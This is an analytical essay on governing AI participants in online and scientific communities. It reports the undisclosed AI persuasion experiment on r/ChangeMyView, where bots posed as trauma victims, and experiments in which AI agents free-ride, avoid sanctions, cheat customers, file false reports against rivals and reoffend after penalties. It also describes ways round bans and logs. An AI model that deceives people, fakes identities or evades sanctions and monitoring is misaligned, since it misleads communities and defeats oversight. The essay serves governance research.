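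A delta shows that someone was persuaded, whether or not the argument was sound. Some of the evidence was invented. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Giving weight to first-hand experience can be reasonable, and readers couldn't check an anonymous stranger's life story. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony, or show that people had become careless.

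The researchers wrote that no user ever raised a concern that AI had written the comments. But some users may have suspected it and kept quiet, since the moderators had to reassure members that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking one of the forum's rules. Reddit itself had more success, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*.

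The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment and that the forum bans undisclosed AI content. They would have refused permission if asked. They also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

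Other critics worried more about the forum than about the individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't. Someone who suspects every stranger of being a bot has less reason to take an opposing argument seriously, so secret AI members can damage debate even when everyone in it is human.

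The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers later apologised, said they would not publish, and permanently stopped using the data.

### What disclosure changes

People can't always tell when a partner is an AI system. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, people spent ten minutes in group chats with AI agents that each played a set character. They identified 30.8% of the agents as AI but also took 27.6% of the humans for AI, so they were barely better than guessing. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people worked alone with one agent for 40 minutes, and 94.5% recognised that it was an AI, counting those who answered at the midpoint of the scale.

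Disclosing that a member is an AI lets a community apply its own rules and hold an operator responsible, which r/ChangeMyView could not do without disclosure. The effect of disclosure on people's judgment is less certain. Chen and colleagues found that people resisted wording they attributed to AI, but raters on X scored labelled AI notes slightly higher than human ones. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who recognised their partner as an AI agent gave it more instructions and, if anything, left more of the writing to it.

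Accepting fewer of an AI member's claims would not by itself make people better at telling the true ones from the false ones. Suppose an AI member makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and people accept 90% of them, true and false alike. They accept 72 true claims and 18 false ones. If a label identifying the member as an AI lowers their acceptance rate to 60%, they accept 48 true claims and 12 false ones, so a fifth of the claims they accept are still false. If the label instead leads them to check the claims, they might accept the same 72 true claims and only 6 false ones.

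Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment is the only one described here that measured both how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, and it told all participants that the advisers were AI systems. Researchers could repeat it with the advisers labelled as AI for only half of the participants, then withhold advice for the last ten cases. People who had learned from the AI systems should do better on those cases than people who had never received advice, while people who had merely stopped checking should do no better, and perhaps worse.

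## Do reputation and sanctions work on AI participants?

A label identifies a contributor as an AI system, but it doesn't give the system a reason to be honest. Having something to lose is the hardest of the four conditions for an AI participant to meet. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI participant has to meet it, and researchers have begun to test whether rewards and penalties change how AI agents behave.

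### Trust, reliance and responsibility

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which many social epistemologists share. Scientists in a large collaboration can't repeat all of each other's work, and often lack the expertise to check it. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis therefore has to trust the statistician, not just rely on her. A climber whose rope breaks is only disappointed in it, but a biologist is betrayed if the statistician fakes a result, because the statistician could have acted otherwise and has to answer for it. Training, peer review and careful records keep this trust from being blind.

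The same account covers scientific instruments, as long as a trustworthy person understands how they work and takes responsibility for them. Koskinen thinks it doesn't cover many AI systems, because their computations are so fast and complex that nobody can fully grasp how they reach a result. Nobody can therefore take full responsibility for the result. The system can't take responsibility either, because it isn't a moral agent.

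Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen's standard is too demanding. Parents don't know what goes on in a three-year-old's brain, yet they are usually liable for the damage the child does. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, and may think of their reasons only after reaching a conclusion. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody, including the researcher, could take responsibility for a researcher's work. Peters thinks it is enough that someone can design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Validation, reporting rules and independent audits would then do for AI systems what similar checks already do for scientists. He also worries that Koskinen's standard would excuse the companies that build these systems from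 responsibility.

Peters is right that full understanding is too strict a requirement, since an editor can discover that a source doesn't exist without knowing why a model invented it. But his own standard requires someone who can monitor and control the system. A laboratory can monitor its image classifier by testing it every week on images the laboratory has already identified. TomWikiAssist and the agent in the matplotlib dispute, however, ran with little supervision, and the volunteers who dealt with them could not be sure who was in charge, which made any liability on the operator's part of little use to them.

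Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that people accept a scientist's imperfect explanations because a scientist who gives unreliable ones loses reputation, may face sanctions and has to answer further questions. AI agents face no such consequences. As a substitute, Mo wants research tools to record every prompt, output and decision automatically, and to link each conclusion to the data behind it. Software would check all the records, and people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious, and fully review the most important claims. A named person would be responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

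These records would help people find errors, but they would replace only part of what a reputation does. Fear of disgrace can stop a scientist from inventing data, whereas a log discourages fabrication only if someone reads it and someone else could suffer for what it shows. Mo also acknowledges that the records would require storage and paperwork and raise privacy problems, and these burdens could fall hardest on poorer research groups.

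Another possibility is to admit AI systems as members. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that communities grant membership and responsibility, and have changed who receives them before. If future AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to refuse them membership. Present systems stake no reputation on their claims and don't answer to professional norms, although their developers can be held responsible for them. Heidari and Mohseni would keep human checks even on AI members until someone could confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI. They also think one purpose of science is for people to understand the world, which AI members could not do for them.

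Making an AI model a member would not by itself make sanctions work. If a journal declared a model a member, the model would behave as it did before. Penalties work on companies, which are not people either, because companies have money and managers who want to keep it. Showing that a penalty works on an AI participant requires evidence that the participant's conduct changes when its standing is at risk.

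### Free riders and contracts

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models in a game that economists use to study free riding. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the seven. If all seven gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one kept all 20 while the rest gave everything, the free rider ended up with 47.4 and the others with 27.4.

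Before contributing, players chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could punish or reward one another. Members of the second group received 20 extra tokens for this. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. If all seven players were in this group, six punishment tokens would take 18 tokens from a lone free rider, more than the 15.4 gained by free riding. But each player would prefer the others to spend their tokens on the punishment.

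| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Some of the o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly avoided the group where others could punish them. o1-mini's output gave the reason that without enforcement it would earn the most by contributing nothing. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run.

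Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people in the original human experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Llama may have contributed generously whether or not anyone could punish it, so comparing it with o1-mini doesn't establish that sanctions worked on Llama and failed on o1-mini.

Newer models rarely cooperate without an incentive, whether or not they reason first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play hurts everyone. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 points and the other gets 0.

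The researchers then added mechanisms that could reward cooperation. In some runs, the same players met repeatedly. In others, they met new partners each round and could see a partner's record, which served as a reputation. Players could also let a mediator choose for them under a published plan, such as cooperating if both players had delegated their decision and defecting if only one had. Or they could sign a contract that, for example, required defectors to give the other player 2 points. A lone defector would then end up with 1 point instead of 3, so cooperating would earn more.

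Without any mechanism, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Reputation raised this to 32%, but only to 23% when players also saw the records of their partners' earlier partners. Repeated meetings achieved 59%, mediation 70% and contracts 80%. In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players. Contracts and mediation probably did better because they directly changed the consequences of a choice, whereas reputation works only if future partners interpret it sensibly.

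The models usually defected against partners who had just defected, so a bad record had consequences. But they often cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In a community that behaved like this, even an honest agent would gain by starting again under a new name.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switched to whichever models earned most. Payoffs then rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level under repetition, mediation and contracts. They rose because users abandoned the models that did badly, not because any model learned from its losses. A penalty can therefore change which AI systems are in a community by changing which ones operators choose.

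### Dishonest experts with reputations to lose

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both the experts and the customers in a market where, as in medicine, customers can't judge which treatment they need. Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Half of the customers' problems were small and half were big. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth $10 to the customer, who had to pay even if the treatment failed. Experts could therefore profit by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

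In some of these markets, customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, while in others the experts' names changed every round. Recognition did not stop cheating by experts who were instructed to care only about their own payoff. The customers together earned $55 when they could recognise experts and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

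Reputation made experts with no stated objective cheat slightly less, though still often, and raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184. Instructions had a larger effect. Experts told to care about fairness or the joint payoff rarely cheated customers out of a cure. But those told to care about fairness often gave expensive treatments that customers didn't need, and those who maximised the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost money.

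Reputation was weak partly because customers kept returning to cheap experts who had cheated them. Each customer also saw only his own dealings, so an expert who cheated one customer didn't lose the others. A public record might have worked better, but only if customers had used it. In separate single-round markets, Erlei and Meub required experts to solve every problem. All customers then took part, because no expert could leave their problems unsolved, but the selfish experts still overcharged.

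### When members report one another

A community can also ask members to report misconduct, but a dishonest member can report honest ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated AI marketers competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing businesses sharing a lake. Half of the agents in each setting were inclined to break the rules. In one version, these agents came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Any agent could report another, and under the simplest rule a single report removed the reported agent.

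In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents reported innocent competitors, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the bad agents mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

The researchers then had a small language model check each report before they removed any agent, which helped. They also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This often worked best against agents explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, but it also punished agents for honest mistakes. In the chatbot setting with the specially trained agents, it did worse than removing agents at random.

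The most dependable rule gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + ... + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed, f is the number that turned out to be false, and k sets the weight of false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3. The checker investigates a target once the scores of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so one newcomer's report is enough. With k = 3, an agent with four confirmed and four false reports has a score of 6/37, or 0.16, so five such agents would have to report a target to trigger a check. If false reports counted no more than confirmed ones, the agent's score would be 6/11, or 0.55, and it could go on mixing true and false reports indefinitely.

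This rule ranked first or second among the five in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The results show which agents it removed, but not whether the threat of removal made any agent more honest. Removed agents also couldn't return, whereas in an open community an agent with a score of 0.16 could go back to 0.67 by registering under a new name.

### Punishing an agent without changing it

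Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied how agents behaved after punishment. They put ten agents built on Grok in a simulated town where the agents could work, vote, steal, intimidate and set fires. They chose Grok because a similar town of Grok agents had collapsed into violence in an earlier project. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the offender paid a penalty if a report was proven.

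After 49 of the 57 penalties, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. Seven of the other eight penalties came just before the simulation ended. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the penalties. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them.

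The other nine agents may have responded to the risk of punishment. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended largely on witnesses, and 11 when a signed record of every action could prove a reported crime. But each setup was run only five times, and in the second, the agents were also told in their instructions that proof was certain.

In an earlier set of runs, signing every action had no clear effect on crime when the record wasn't used for enforcement. This is a problem for Mo's proposal if nobody acts on the logs. Blocking criminal actions before they took effect prevented every crime, whatever an agent's instructions were. Code review works the same way when a change has to wait for a maintainer. A misleading paragraph is harder for software to block than an action it recognises, such as theft.

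The three researchers developed the system they tested, which is a reason for caution, and one agent's unusual instructions account for most of the crime. Their explanation is still plausible. A penalty may not change an agent's behaviour if it doesn't change the agent's instructions.

### From games to real communities

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the agents what was at stake. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that such games show that models can respond to a stake someone describes to them, but reveal little about what they treat as important elsewhere. For example, a purchasing agent might have instructions to get a good deal while its training also inclines it to help the supplier, and nobody has given it a score for either. Models may also recognise a famous game from their training text and play it as that text suggests.

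Some features of the games make sanctions look more effective than they would be in practice. In the games, an agent usually reads the consequences of each round before its next move, but in practice it may never learn that editors deleted its article last week. Other features probably exaggerate misconduct. Few operators would tell an agent to care only about its own payoff, or ask it to create conflict as Anchor's instructions did.

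Anagnou and Salge warn that a sanctioned agent might also apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before, so researchers should measure its actions. A fair test in a real community would compare agents that run on the same model and do the same work, but tell only some of them when they lose rights. If the agents that were told then made fewer false claims than the rest, the sanction would have changed their conduct.

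### Where a correction can lodge

Suppose an AI participant cites a court case that doesn't exist, and someone points this out. Whether the AI makes the same mistake again depends on where the correction ends up.

| Where the correction goes | Who can put it there | How long it lasts | Which other copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Anyone the agent is answering | Until the conversation ends or the model can no longer see that part | None |
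| Stored memory | The agent, its user or its operator, depending on the system | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Those that share the memory |
| The agent's instructions | Usually the operator | Until someone rewrites them | Those that run on the same instructions |
| The model's weights | The developer, or anyone who can retrain a copy | Until later training changes it | Those that use the retrained version |
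| The operator's own habits | The operator, perhaps under pressure from the community | As long as the operator keeps to them | All the agents that operator runs |

A critic can usually influence a model only within the current conversation, which is also where the penalties in most of the experiments had their effect. Developers use rewards and penalties during training to change the model's weights, and those changes last much longer. Anagnou and Salge describe what remains after training as an "emulated stake". The model may act as if pleasing users matters to it, although nobody is rewarding it any more. A ban from an encyclopedia doesn't retrain the model, though a developer could use the same training process to make it more careful about citations.

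Corrections that reach many copies also do more damage when they are wrong. If a critic mistakenly says that a real court case doesn't exist, the error disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. But if the developer trains the model on that complaint, every copy of the new version may reject the case. This is a good reason not to give every critic access to the weights, even though criticism then has to pass through the operator or developer.

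### Why bans are weak

As on Wikipedia and GitHub, a banned agent can return under a new name, and its other copies can keep participating under their own names. How much this weakens the ban depends on how hard or expensive it is to get a new account.

Suppose moderators catch one false contribution in five and ban the account responsible. On average, an account then gets four false contributions through before its ban. If each is worth $2 to the operator, the account brings in $8. When a new account costs $1, the operator makes an average of $7 per account and has no reason to stop. A $20 deposit, lost on a ban, would turn this into a loss. If moderators instead caught half of the false contributions, an account would get only one through on average, and a $3 deposit would be enough.

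A deposit also keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it and makes mistaken bans expensive. Communities can ask for work instead of money, as X does with its trial notes for AI writers, but an agent can do fifty trial tasks far more easily than a person can.

Operators can also keep an account and change the model behind it. After an agent has made 200 accurate contributions, for example, its operator could switch to a cheaper model and keep the agent's reputation. An identifier that shows only the account's name would then mislead people. This is a reason to include the model version, as the credentials that Marchal and colleagues propose could.

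### Holding operators to account

Törnberg would place obligations on operators, who usually have something to lose, rather than on their agents. Operators would earn reviewing credits through adequate reviews and editorial work, and use them when their agents submit papers. Papers that need more evaluation would require more credits. If the credits belong to the operator, renaming an agent doesn't remove the obligation. He warns that operators might collude to earn credits.

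Even when an agent's operator is named, the model's developer may be the one who needs to fix an error. The operator chooses the agent's instructions and how closely to supervise it, so it is reasonable to hold the operator responsible for ignoring complaints. But if agents with many different operators invent the same kind of source, the fault is more likely to lie in the model, and only the developer may be able to correct it. A community could publish error rates by model version, which would give developers a commercial reason to respond. A trusted third party could vouch for operators who need to remain anonymous.

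Complete logs would help a community decide who was at fault, but someone has to keep them honestly. In another part of their study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town's only record. When the host cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints that agents filed. When every organisation checked the record for itself, none of the same false reports succeeded. A journal whose own agents write papers should therefore let outsiders keep and check copies of its logs. However, Törnberg notes that agents might use public information to coordinate in ways nobody has authorised.

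Communities can also let an AI participant earn rights through past accuracy. Like the quotas on X, this limits the damage an unreliable agent can do even if the agent doesn't respond to penalties. But a short record is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that is wrong 6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting fifty contributions in a row right. An agent could also earn its rights on easy cases and then use them on hard ones, so a good record in correcting dates shouldn't entitle it to summarise medical research unchecked.

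Törnberg proposes giving editorial authority to agents with a good record, but he also wants their decisions to come with public reasons and be open to independent appeal. Without appeals, agents that already had authority could judge who else deserved it. He also wants communities to treat their rules as experiments and revise any that agents find ways around.

Random checks should continue after an agent has earned its rights, and a new model version should have to earn at least some of them again. A community might lower an agent's limit after each update until people have checked fifty of its new contributions. If the developer released an update every month and volunteers could check only forty contributions a month, the agent would never regain its full rights.
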